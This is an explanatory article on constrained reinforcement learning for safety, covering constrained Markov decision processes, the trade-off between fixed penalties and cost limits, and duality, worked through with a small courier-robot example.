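# Constrained and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Safety

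## Rewards, costs and limits

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, often a program that steers a robot or a simulated body, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what the agent does. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to maintain reasonable performance or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

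In constrained reinforcement learning, the most common version today, the designer writes a reward for the task and a separate cost for whatever the agent should avoid, then sets a limit on the cost. OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns reward for getting from one place to another quickly, while traffic safety standards constrain how it drives. Multi-objective reinforcement learning is the wider family of methods that use several scores and some rule for weighing or ranking them.

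### States, actions, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$, the agent is in a state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything else that affects what happens next, such as the battery level of a robot that behaves differently when its battery is low.

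A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for acting, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Some policies always take the same action in the same state, and others choose at random, for example taking one action 80% of the time and another 20%. When the agent must also stay within limits, the best policy may need to choose at random.

Following a policy produces a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward ten steps away counts for 0.90 of its face value, and one a hundred steps away for 0.37. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, the quantity to maximise is the expected return:

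$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward the agent receives at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}$ is the average over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces.

(García and Fernández use "return" for this expectation itself, which can trip up anyone who reads their survey next to later papers.)

The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Most training methods estimate one of these quantities from experience and shift the policy towards actions with a positive advantage.

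### The cost function and its limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as an MDP with extra cost functions $C_1,\dots,C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A cost function has the same form as a reward function: it assigns a number to each transition from one state to the next. It therefore has its own expected discounted total,

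$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $c_t$ is the cost that $C_i$ assigns to step $t$, and its own value and advantage functions. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

The goal in constrained reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total costs all stay within their limits. Policies that meet every limit are called feasible. Costs determine only which policies are feasible, and return alone ranks the feasible ones. A feasible policy with almost no cost therefore ranks no higher than one exactly at the limit with the same return.

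A feasible policy may not exist, because a designer can easily set limits that no policy meets. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one exists, as most work does.

In practice the cost is often simple. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, uses a cost of 1 whenever the robot does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The Safety Gym environments provide these costs, and the human designer chooses the limit.

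Discounting makes a limit harder to interpret. At $\gamma=0.99$, an unsafe event at step 200 adds only 0.13 to the discounted total, and an agent that acts unsafely at every step forever reaches a total of 100. A discounted limit of 25 therefore does not limit the agent to 25 unsafe events. Ray and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by summing costs without discounting over finite episodes, so the total is an ordinary count. The courier example does the same on a much smaller scale.

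### The courier example

A delivery robot takes one of three routes on each trip, and its designer wants an average of no more than 0.3 near-misses per trip.

| Route | Reward per trip | Near-misses per trip, on average | Within the limit if the robot always takes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Side | 6 | 0.5 | No |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | No |

As a CMDP this is about as small as one can get. There is a single decision, every trip is an episode of one step, and discounting plays no part. The cost function is 1 if the trip had a near-miss and 0 if it did not. On the side route that is a coin toss, which the formalism handles by letting the state after the trip record whether a near-miss occurred. If the robot takes the routes with probabilities $p_{\text{slow}}$, $p_{\text{side}}$ and $p_{\text{fast}}$, then

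$$J = 4p_{\text{slow}} + 6p_{\text{side}} + 10p_{\text{fast}},\qquad J_C = 0.5p_{\text{side}} + p_{\text{fast}} \le 0.3.$$

Suppose the robot starts by choosing all three routes equally often. Its expected reward is 20/3, about 6.67, and its expected cost is 0.5, which is over the limit. The fast route has a reward advantage of 3.33 over this starting policy, so an ordinary learning algorithm would train the robot to take it on every trip. But the fast route also has a cost advantage of +0.5, which means it incurs more cost than the starting policy does on average. The slow route has a cost advantage of −0.5 and a reward advantage of −2.67. Every constrained method has to trade off reward advantages against cost advantages.

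If the slow route closed, the problem would have no solution, because the lowest remaining cost would be 0.5, which is above the limit. With the slow route open, the best policy under the limit earns more than the reward of 4 that the robot would get by taking that route on every trip.

### Where the formalism comes from

Operations researchers solved problems of this kind decades before anyone trained a neural network on them. In the early 1980s, the Arizona Department of Transportation needed to decide which roads to repair and when. According to *20/30 Hindsight*, a later account of the system, the department modelled road wear as a Markov process and used linear programming to find the cheapest maintenance that kept the network at specified standards. Cost was the objective and road condition was the constraint. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982) report in *A Statewide Pavement Management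 System* that the system covered 7,400 miles of highway and saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of the state's preservation budget.

Communication networks were another source. Network operators have to decide which calls to admit and how to route them, and they may have promised some users limits on delay and data loss (Altman, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*). The standard mathematical reference is *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999), which covers a single controller that minimises one cost while inequality constraints bound the others. It builds on papers such as *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998), which compares two linear programs for such problems, one the dual of the other, and proves that they have the same optimal value under suitable conditions. The linear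 programs in this tradition take the transition probabilities as known, so the controller's policy can be computed without learning.

The 2015 survey by García and Fernández splits safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The constrained criterion is one of four entries in the first group, alongside worst-case criteria, risk-sensitive criteria and a few borrowed from finance. New York State's tax department had already deployed one of the survey's examples, a tax collection system that learned under legal, business and resource constraints.

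Achiam and colleagues applied CMDPs to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, using neural network policies with thousands of parameters to control simulated walking robots. Two years later, Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, and released 18 environments with safety constraints for comparing methods. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that researchers did not agree on the right formalism. That has largely changed, and Kushwaha and colleagues now describe the CMDP as the prevalent one.

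### Obeying a limit and choosing the right one

The claim that an agent "satisfies its constraint" is ambiguous, since it may refer to the finished policy or to everything the agent did during training. Neither meaning implies that the constraint was a good one.

Suppose the courier robot spends 300 trips trying the three routes equally often and then settles on the slow route for good. The final policy has no near-misses, but the exploratory trips produced about 150, or 0.5 a trip against a limit of 0.3. Those near-misses harm no one in a simulator, but on a real street they would put people at risk.

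Ray and colleagues measure the two separately. They report the average total cost of the policy at the end of training and the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. They admit that a long run can average away bad behaviour at the start. In the courier example, stopping training after 400 trips gives a cost rate of 150/400, or 0.375, which is over the limit. If the robot keeps taking the slow route until trip 1,000, the rate falls to 0.15, half the limit, with the same 150 near-misses.

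Theoretical guarantees of safety during training are rare. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists whether each algorithm has a guarantee of safety during training, after training has converged, or at neither point. For limits on expected total cost, the kind defined above, it lists 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with an environment. Only one has a guarantee both during training and after convergence, five have one only after convergence, and twelve have none.

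Constrained Policy Optimization is among the twelve, although Achiam and colleagues say it guarantees that the constraints are nearly satisfied at every update. This is probably because their theorem bounds how far one idealised update can overshoot the limit, while the algorithm people run only approximates that update. Methods that train only on existing records cannot break a limit during training, because the agent never acts, but the resulting policy can still break one when used.

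Meeting a limit doesn't show that the limit is right. García and Fernández put the choice of its value first among the drawbacks of the constrained approach, since it can be too permissive or too restrictive. A limit of 0.3 near-misses per trip allows the courier robot 300 in a thousand trips. If the people on the street would accept only 100, a robot that meets its limit can still cause three times as many as they would accept, and its training curves won't show the problem.

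Ray and colleagues consider the objection that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem (getting an agent to do what its user intends) from the reward to the cost. They answer that designers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a learned cost would carry over between tasks better than a learned reward, since "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. This is a reasonable case for keeping reward and cost separate, but it doesn't remove the objection, because a learned cost function can also be wrong.

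### The decisions a builder faces

Anyone who builds a constrained agent first has to decide whether to use a limit or whether a fixed penalty in the reward is enough. With a limit, the builder needs to know what kind of policy can be optimal under it, and whether the problem is small and well understood enough to solve exactly, without training. If there are several things to protect, the builder has to either weight them or put them in a strict order of priority. The builder also has to choose what to limit, such as the average over all trips (as for the courier robot), the worst tenth of trips, or every step.

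One method adjusts the weight on cost during training, while others restrict each policy update or block individual actions. Where the agent learns also matters. If it has to explore a real, unfamiliar environment, the limits apply from the first trip. Training on a fixed dataset avoids the danger of exploration, but the builder has only what the records contain.

The builder also has to supply the cost function. Near-misses are easy to count by hand, but for many harms the builder has to learn the cost from demonstrations or human judgments, as developers do when they train a language model to be helpful without being harmful. A learned cost function will have errors, so the builder has to find out how the agent behaves when the cost is wrong and which tests would catch this before deployment.

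## Choosing between a penalty and a limit

To make an agent avoid something, a designer can pick a weight $w$, subtract $w$ times the cost from the reward at every step, and train the agent on the difference with any ordinary algorithm. The constrained problem instead keeps the cost separate and limits its total. If the cost counts near-misses, a designer using a penalty chooses how much each one reduces the reward and finds out after training how many occur. Setting a limit lets the designer choose the maximum number in advance, but the training method then has to find a way to meet it.

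### Trying every penalty on the courier

At weight $w$, a trip scores 4 on the slow route, $6-0.5w$ on average on the side route and $10-w$ on the fast route. A robot that maximises this score takes whichever route scores highest.

| Weight $w$ | Slow | Side | Fast | Route the robot learns | Near-misses per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 | Fast | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 5 | Fast | 1 |
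| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | Slow, fast or any mix | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2.5 | 3 | Slow | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | −4 | −10 | Slow | 0 |

The robot always takes the fast route when the penalty weight is below 6 and the slow route when it is above 6. It never chooses the side route, which beats the slow route only at weights below 4, where the fast route beats both. At exactly 6, every mix of slow and fast trips scores 4. One of those mixes averages the 0.3 near-misses the designer wanted, but the robot would choose it only by chance because the others score just as well. Changing the weight can therefore reliably produce an average of 1 or 0 near-misses, but not 0.3.

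Trained agents can also change behavior abruptly as the penalty weight rises. In Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, agents had to remove patterns from SafeLife, a grid-based puzzle world, without side effects on the rest of it. Below a weight of about 0.35, the weight made little difference to safety or performance. Just above that, performance fell quickly before side effects did, so the agents did badly on both. At slightly higher weights, side effects dropped to almost nothing. The change was less abrupt on a second task, in which agents built patterns, so not every problem has a jump as sharp as the courier's.

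### The case for a separate limit

When Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym in 2019, they argued that designers should write safety requirements separately from the task. Engineers already approach system safety this way. They identify hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, and constrain the system to avoid them. With a single reward, the designer has to turn such a requirement into a trade-off and can't check before training whether a given weight will produce the required behaviour. If the weight is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

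OpenAI's example of the problem with fixed penalties is a car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly and paying the fines. A designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it. The adjustable multipliers in a later section are based on this idea.

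The same thing happens to the courier if the company starts paying 12 for a fast trip instead of 10. With a weight of 7, the slow route used to win by 4 to 3. Now the fast route scores 5, so the robot switches to it and has a near-miss on every trip, even though the safety term hasn't changed. The designer has to raise the weight above 8 to make the robot prefer the slow route again. The limit of 0.3 can stay the same because it applies to near-misses and does not depend on the reward.

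A penalty weight may not carry over even between two versions of the same experiment. *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in ICLR Blogposts, reproduced an earlier paper that penalised a simulated walking robot for the torque its motors used. The robot's reward was −0.4 at a weight of 0.1 in the original, but about 1,500 at a weight of 1 in the reproduction. In the reproduction, the robot applied no torque and stood still at weights of 10 and 100, while at weights near 0 it walked with hectic steps and fell over.

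Ray and colleagues also point out that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The limit marks that point, whereas under a fixed penalty the agent gains as much from removing the last near-miss as from removing the first.

Their argument about safety during training is weaker. A fixed weight does nothing to ensure it, even if the optimal policy for that weight avoids every hazard, but setting a limit doesn't ensure it either. They acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not describe how to explore within the limits, and hardly any of the algorithms that Wachi and colleagues listed for expected total cost guarantee safety during training.

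A limit is also only easier to set than a weight if its units mean something. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, achieve this by allowing only 0-or-1 costs like Safety Gym's, each of which marks one particular behaviour. If $Z = 1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots$ is the sum of the discount factors over an episode, then

$$J_C(\pi) = Z\cdot\Pr(\text{the behaviour occurs at a given step}),$$

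where the probability gives earlier steps more weight. A limit $d$ on the total therefore allows the behaviour on a fraction $d/Z$ of steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and with long episodes, $Z$ is about 100, so the discounted limit of 25 from the previous section lets the agent be unsafe a quarter of the time. Few people would see that in the number 25, but anyone can judge 25%. With less transparent costs, some researchers had to train an unconstrained agent first, just to find out what range of limits made sense.

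### Adding more requirements

Roy and colleagues were interested in video game characters, whose designers may have many small demands about behaviour, so they tested how well penalties work as the demands add up. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

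| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met every requirement and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

With five requirements, the same search would take 16,807 runs. The shrinking number of successes is the more serious problem, because a designer who can run the whole search may still find no weights that work. The two pairs of weights that worked in the second search were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, so the right value for each weight depended on the other. A finer grid might contain good weights, so the 343 failures don't prove that none exist. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a better search would make good weights easier to find.

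Limits also caused problems. When Roy and colleagues imposed five requirements at once as limits, with weights that adjusted during training, the agent satisfied them but failed completely at the navigation task. It met the requirements and completed the task after they added another constraint, requiring it to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The designer still had to intervene, but specifying another desired behaviour is easier than searching for a penalty weight with no obvious meaning.

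### When no violation is acceptable

All of this assumes that a few violations are tolerable. If the courier's limit were 0, only the slow route would meet it, and any penalty weight above 6 would make that route optimal. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact because a finite weight gives the same optimal policy as the constraint.

The penalty weight has to exceed 6, the most reward that the robot can gain per additional near-miss. Compared with the slow route, the fast route earns 6 more reward and brings one more near-miss, a gain of 6 per near-miss. The side route earns 2 more reward and brings half a near-miss more, a gain of 4 per near-miss.

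In longer tasks the harm may come well after the action that caused it, and discounting shrinks it. A theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) covers this case. It treats each unsafe state as a trap, in which the agent stays forever and receives $-C$ at every step. Suppose that other rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and that an unsafe action leads to the trap within $H$ steps. After such an action the agent collects at best $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then $-C$ forever. An agent that stays safe collects at worst $r_{\min}$ forever. Comparing the two discounted sums, the safe action is better whenever

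$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty $C$ has to exceed 0.11 if the harm follows within 10 steps, 1.7 within 100 steps and 151 within 500. The proof behind these thresholds also assumes that some policy never risks a violation.

Ending the episode on a violation works similarly, because the agent loses whatever it would have earned afterwards. *MOPA* does this because people who meet danger tend to stop at once. The resulting process has the same optimal value function as the constrained one, provided that the lost future reward exceeds what the agent gains from the violation. Suppose the courier robot makes ten trips a day and a near-miss ends its day's work. It takes the slow route for nine trips, since a near-miss would forfeit too much later reward. On the tenth it has no later reward to lose, so it takes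 the fast route, which gives it 46 for the day and one near-miss every day. Adding a penalty above 6 removes the incentive to take the fast route.

Termination can backfire. Roy and colleagues warn that an agent that receives penalties throughout an episode may learn to end it as soon as it can.

### Letting the agent find the penalty

In most problems nobody knows how much reward a violation could earn, so nobody knows how large the penalty must be. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have the agent estimate the penalty during training. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state and uses the difference as the penalty for unsafe transitions. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm and adds no new setting to tune. They report that agents using it learned safe policies in high-dimensional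 continuous control tasks.

The penalty replaces the reward of the unsafe transition, as Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) explain in *ROSARL*, a poster on the same approach. If the courier's value estimates had ranged from 4 to 10, the penalty would be 6. A fast trip would then score −6, a side trip would average 0 (6 half the time, −6 the other half), and a slow trip would still score 4, so the robot would take the slow route. The rule is an approximation. Finding the smallest sufficient penalty exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

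The same group had set out the theory and a fuller comparison three years earlier, in *ROSARL* (2023). They prove that an optimal policy minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards, if the reward there is below

$$(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}.$$

$R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ bound the task rewards, $D$ measures how long the agent can take to reach an end state, and $C$ (not the penalty above) measures how much the agent's choice of policy can change its chance of ending safely. When that choice makes little difference, the penalty has to be larger.

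Their main test was a hard navigation task in Safety Gym. They compared trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) using their learned penalty with standard TRPO, which ignores costs, and with two methods given a cost limit of 0, a version of TRPO that adjusts its penalty weight and Constrained Policy Optimization. All three baselines earned high returns, but their failure rates stayed relatively high because they had learned short, risky runs that often ended in a collision. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned a lower return.

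The setup of this comparison favors the penalty. The method applies only to unsafe states that end the episode. It was compared with constrained methods at a limit of 0, whereas earlier work usually sets a limit of about 25, according to the 2024 poster. The method also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, although the researchers note that breaking a vase should count for less than hitting a baby.

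### Why very large penalties slow learning

Since any weight above 6 works for the courier, a designer could pick a million to be certain. The optimal policy would be the same, but an agent that learns from experience could take far longer to find it. *ROSARL* tests penalties from −5 to 0 for entering lava on a grid. Small penalties gave unsafe policies, and large ones slowed convergence.

Noise is one reason. Suppose a robot chooses between two streets, each with an unavoidable 1% chance of a near-miss, and one gives 1 more reward per trip than the other. At a weight of 10, the penalty adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1 per trip, similar to the difference the robot needs to detect. At a weight of 1,000, the standard deviation is about 100. The number of trips needed to detect a fixed difference grows with the square of the noise, so the robot needs roughly 10,000 times as many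 trips at the higher weight.

Large penalties also cause a problem for neural networks, because they produce large errors and therefore large updates. Roy and colleagues showed this by requiring an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and raising the penalty weight as long as the agent failed. The critic's error diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they kept the weights within a fixed range.

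A severe penalty can also teach the agent to avoid a whole region before it has discovered that the goal lies beyond it. As an agent becomes safer, it encounters fewer violations to learn from. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* that this worsens the agent's estimates of which states are safe, which in turn makes its policy less safe. This problem affects both penalties and limits when the aim is zero violations.

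### Which requirement suits which form

A limit is the better choice when people will accept some amount of the harm and can say how much, such as "no more than 0.3 near-misses per trip". A fixed penalty cannot reliably meet such a requirement. A limit is also better when there are several such requirements or when the reward is likely to change.

Some methods write the limit into the reward, which may change what the limit means. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies the reward by a factor that stays near 1 while the predicted total cost is well below the limit, reaches 0 at the limit and turns sharply negative beyond it. In the courier example, a fast or side trip has a predicted cost above 0.3, so its reward becomes zero or negative. The robot therefore always takes the slow route, which meets the limit but uses none of the near-misses the limit allows.

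A penalty suits a harm that must never happen, provided the agent can avoid it entirely and the designer can bound the reward the agent could gain from a violation. It helps if the violation ends the episode, as a crash usually does. A penalty is also right when the harm has a real price in money. If each near-miss cost the delivery company 5 in compensation and nothing else mattered, a weight of 5 would be correct, and the robot would be right to take the fast route every time.

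Penalties also have an advantage when zero harm is impossible. If the slow route closes, the constrained problem has no solution, but a robot with a penalty weight above 8 would still take the side route, the less dangerous of the two that remain.

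## The mathematics of decision processes with limits

When a problem has finitely many states and actions and the builder knows the transition probabilities, the builder can compute the best policy under a limit exactly, without training. Most practical problems are too large for that, but the builder can still use the same mathematics to determine the form of the best policy and how large the penalty weight can get.

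### Counting visits

The return is a complicated function of the policy, because an early action changes which states the agent meets later. It is a much simpler function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. The occupancy measure of a policy $\pi$ records these visits, discounting the later ones:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

If $r(s,a)$ and $c(s,a)$ are the average reward and cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, then

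$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Both totals are linear in $\rho$. (Many papers multiply $\rho$ by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to 1.)

Not every table of numbers is an occupancy measure. The visits to a state must equal the probability $\beta(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from everywhere else:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s|s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

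There is one such flow equation per state. *Linear programming formulation*, a chapter of online notes, explains that, conversely, every non-negative table that satisfies all of these equations belongs to some policy. That policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the visits to the action there divided by the visits to the state, $\pi(a|s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. In a state with no visits, the policy can take any action.

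Averaging two policies shows why it helps to describe a policy by its occupancy measure. Suppose a robot carrying a parcel can turn left or right at a junction. Left ends the trip, and right leads to a second junction, where only another right turn delivers the parcel. One policy always turns right and always delivers, while another always turns left and never delivers. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns right half the time at each junction, so it delivers on only a quarter of its trips. If we instead average their occupancy measures and recover a policy from the result, that policy turns right half the time at the first junction and always at the second, because only the first policy ever reaches the second junction and it always turns right there. The recovered policy delivers on half its trips, which is the average of the two original delivery rates.

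Occupancy measures therefore form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is another. Since reward and cost are linear in $\rho$, the achievable pairs of expected cost and expected reward form a convex set too. Finding the best policy becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints:

$$\max_{\rho\ge 0}\;\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to the flow equations and}\quad\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\le d_i\;\text{ for each } i.$$

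Each limit adds one row to the linear program. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10,000 unknowns, which a standard solver can handle. A walking robot's joint angles vary continuously, so it has infinitely many states, and its builder has to approximate the problem or train a policy.

### The courier solved

The courier example has one state, so its flow equation only requires the three route probabilities to add up to 1. The expected reward and the expected number of near-misses are linear in these probabilities, so the example is already a linear program.

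Each route can be plotted as a point, with near-misses on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical. The achievable pairs fill the triangle with corners at slow (0, 4), side (0.5, 6) and fast (1, 10). At 0.5 near-misses, the line from slow to fast gives a reward of 7, compared with 6 for the side route, so the side route never helps. The best reward at a given limit $d$ is therefore on that line, at $4+6d$. At $d=0.3$ it is 5.8, which the robot gets by taking the slow route on 70% of trips and the fast route on 30%. Mixing slow and side trips would also meet the limit, but would earn only 5.2.

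The slope of 6 is the multiplier at the optimum. It measures how fast the robot's best possible reward rises as the limit is raised, so going from 0.3 to 0.4 near-misses would add 0.6 to the reward per trip. A builder can show this number to whoever set the limit and ask whether the extra safety is worth the lost reward.

### Duality and the size of the multiplier

The multiplier also comes out of a second problem, the dual. Fix a weight $\lambda\ge 0$ and let the robot maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times the excess over the limit:

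$$g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\;\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big].$$

For a policy within the limit, the subtracted term is zero or negative, so $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best feasible reward for every weight $\lambda$. The dual problem is to find the lowest such bound.

| $\lambda$ | Best route | $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fast | 10 |
| 3 | Fast | 7.9 |
| 6 | Slow, fast or any mix | 5.8 |
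| 9 | Slow | 6.7 |

The lowest bound is 5.8, which equals the reward of the best feasible policy. This equality is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

Such results usually assume Slater's condition, that some policy stays strictly within every limit. The slow route does, with 0 near-misses against a limit of 0.3. Finite problems don't strictly need the condition, because linear programming duality holds without it, as *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) points out. If the courier's limit is 0, no policy is strictly within it, but the original problem and its dual both still have the value 4. The set of optimal multipliers is then unbounded, since every $\lambda$ from 6 upwards is optimal.

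With Slater's condition the cap is easy to derive. Let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal multiplier, $J^*$ the best feasible reward and $\bar\pi$ any policy strictly within the limit. By strong duality, $J^*$ is the maximum of the bracket above at $\lambda^*$, so it is at least what $\bar\pi$ scores there:

$$J^*\ge J(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\,(d-J_C(\bar\pi)),\qquad\text{hence}\qquad\lambda^*\le\frac{J^*-J(\bar\pi)}{d-J_C(\bar\pi)}.$$

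*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) gives this argument for the policy with the most slack. For the courier's slow route, the bound is $(5.8-4)/0.3=6$, which equals the multiplier. A worse choice of $\bar\pi$ gives a looser bound. For example, a robot that takes the slow route on 60% of trips and the side route on the rest earns 4.8 with 0.2 near-misses, and the bound becomes 10.

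$J^*$ is unknown until we solve the problem, but the bound still holds if we replace it with the largest possible reward. The courier can't earn more than 10, so the multiplier is at most $(10-4)/0.3=20$. Algorithms that search for the multiplier during training can use such a bound to keep it from growing too large.

### What zero duality gap does and doesn't give

Deep reinforcement learning doesn't use tables of visits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. This result isn't automatic, because the problem isn't convex in the policy, as the two junctions showed. The proof uses the convexity of the set of occupancy measures to show that the best reward is a concave function of the limits, as the courier's $4+6d$ is. Concavity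 and Slater's condition together imply that the duality gap is zero.

That theorem covers arbitrary policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues therefore assume that the network can imitate any policy closely: in every state, the absolute differences between the two action distributions add up to at most $\epsilon$. The gap is then at most

$$\big(B_0+\lVert\lambda\rVert_1 B\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

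where $B_0$ bounds the reward per step, $B$ is the largest bound on any signal and $\lambda$ holds the multipliers of a slightly tightened problem. With signals no larger than 1, a multiplier of 6, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the gap is at most 7, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

They tested this on a grid where the short route to a goal crosses an unsafe bridge, which the agent has to avoid with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly. When they forced groups of states to share one action distribution, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn the task.

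The assumption is strong. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks mostly output the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't imitate every policy. If the courier's routes were points on a continuous scale from slow to fast, such a network could not choose the two ends 70% and 30% of the time without often choosing the side route, which lies between them.

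Knowing the optimal multiplier gives the right value but may not give the right policy. As the fixed penalties showed, the courier's slow and fast routes tie at the optimal weight, so an ordinary algorithm may still return a policy that breaks the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests, from zero duality gap, that constrained learning is fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning apart from the search for the multiplier, but this is right only about the value. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, warn against the "scalarization fallacy", the belief that fixing the optimal multiplier turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

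Uncertainty about the environment can also create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a small problem in which a transition probability lies between two bounds and the agent has to plan for the worst case. The duality gap is positive unless the bounds coincide. Someone who wants a guarantee despite an imperfect simulator therefore can't assume that the optimal multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem.

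### Why the best policy may randomise

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but the best courier policy has to randomise between two routes because no single route earns 5.8 within the limit.

If a problem has an optimal policy, it has one that randomises in at most as many states as there are limits. This is because a linear program with $k$ constraints that has an optimal solution has one with at most $k$ non-zero entries. With $n$ states and $m$ limits there are $n+m$ constraints. Each state that the policy visits needs at least one non-zero entry, for the action taken there, which leaves at most $m$ entries for second choices. The courier has one state and one limit, so such a policy gives positive probability to at most two of its three routes.

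An optimal policy can also randomize just once, at the start. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a theorem by Feinberg and Rothblum that, with $m$ limits, some optimal solution picks at random among $m+1$ deterministic policies and then follows the chosen one throughout. Each of these policies differs from the next in exactly one state. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) gives a sharper version, proved for long-run averages, in which only the limits that bind at the optimum count toward $m$.

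The two kinds of randomness have the same expected cost but can lead to very different outcomes. A courier that draws a route before every trip will have close to 300 near-misses in 1,000 trips, while one that draws a route once and keeps it has a 30% chance of having 1,000.

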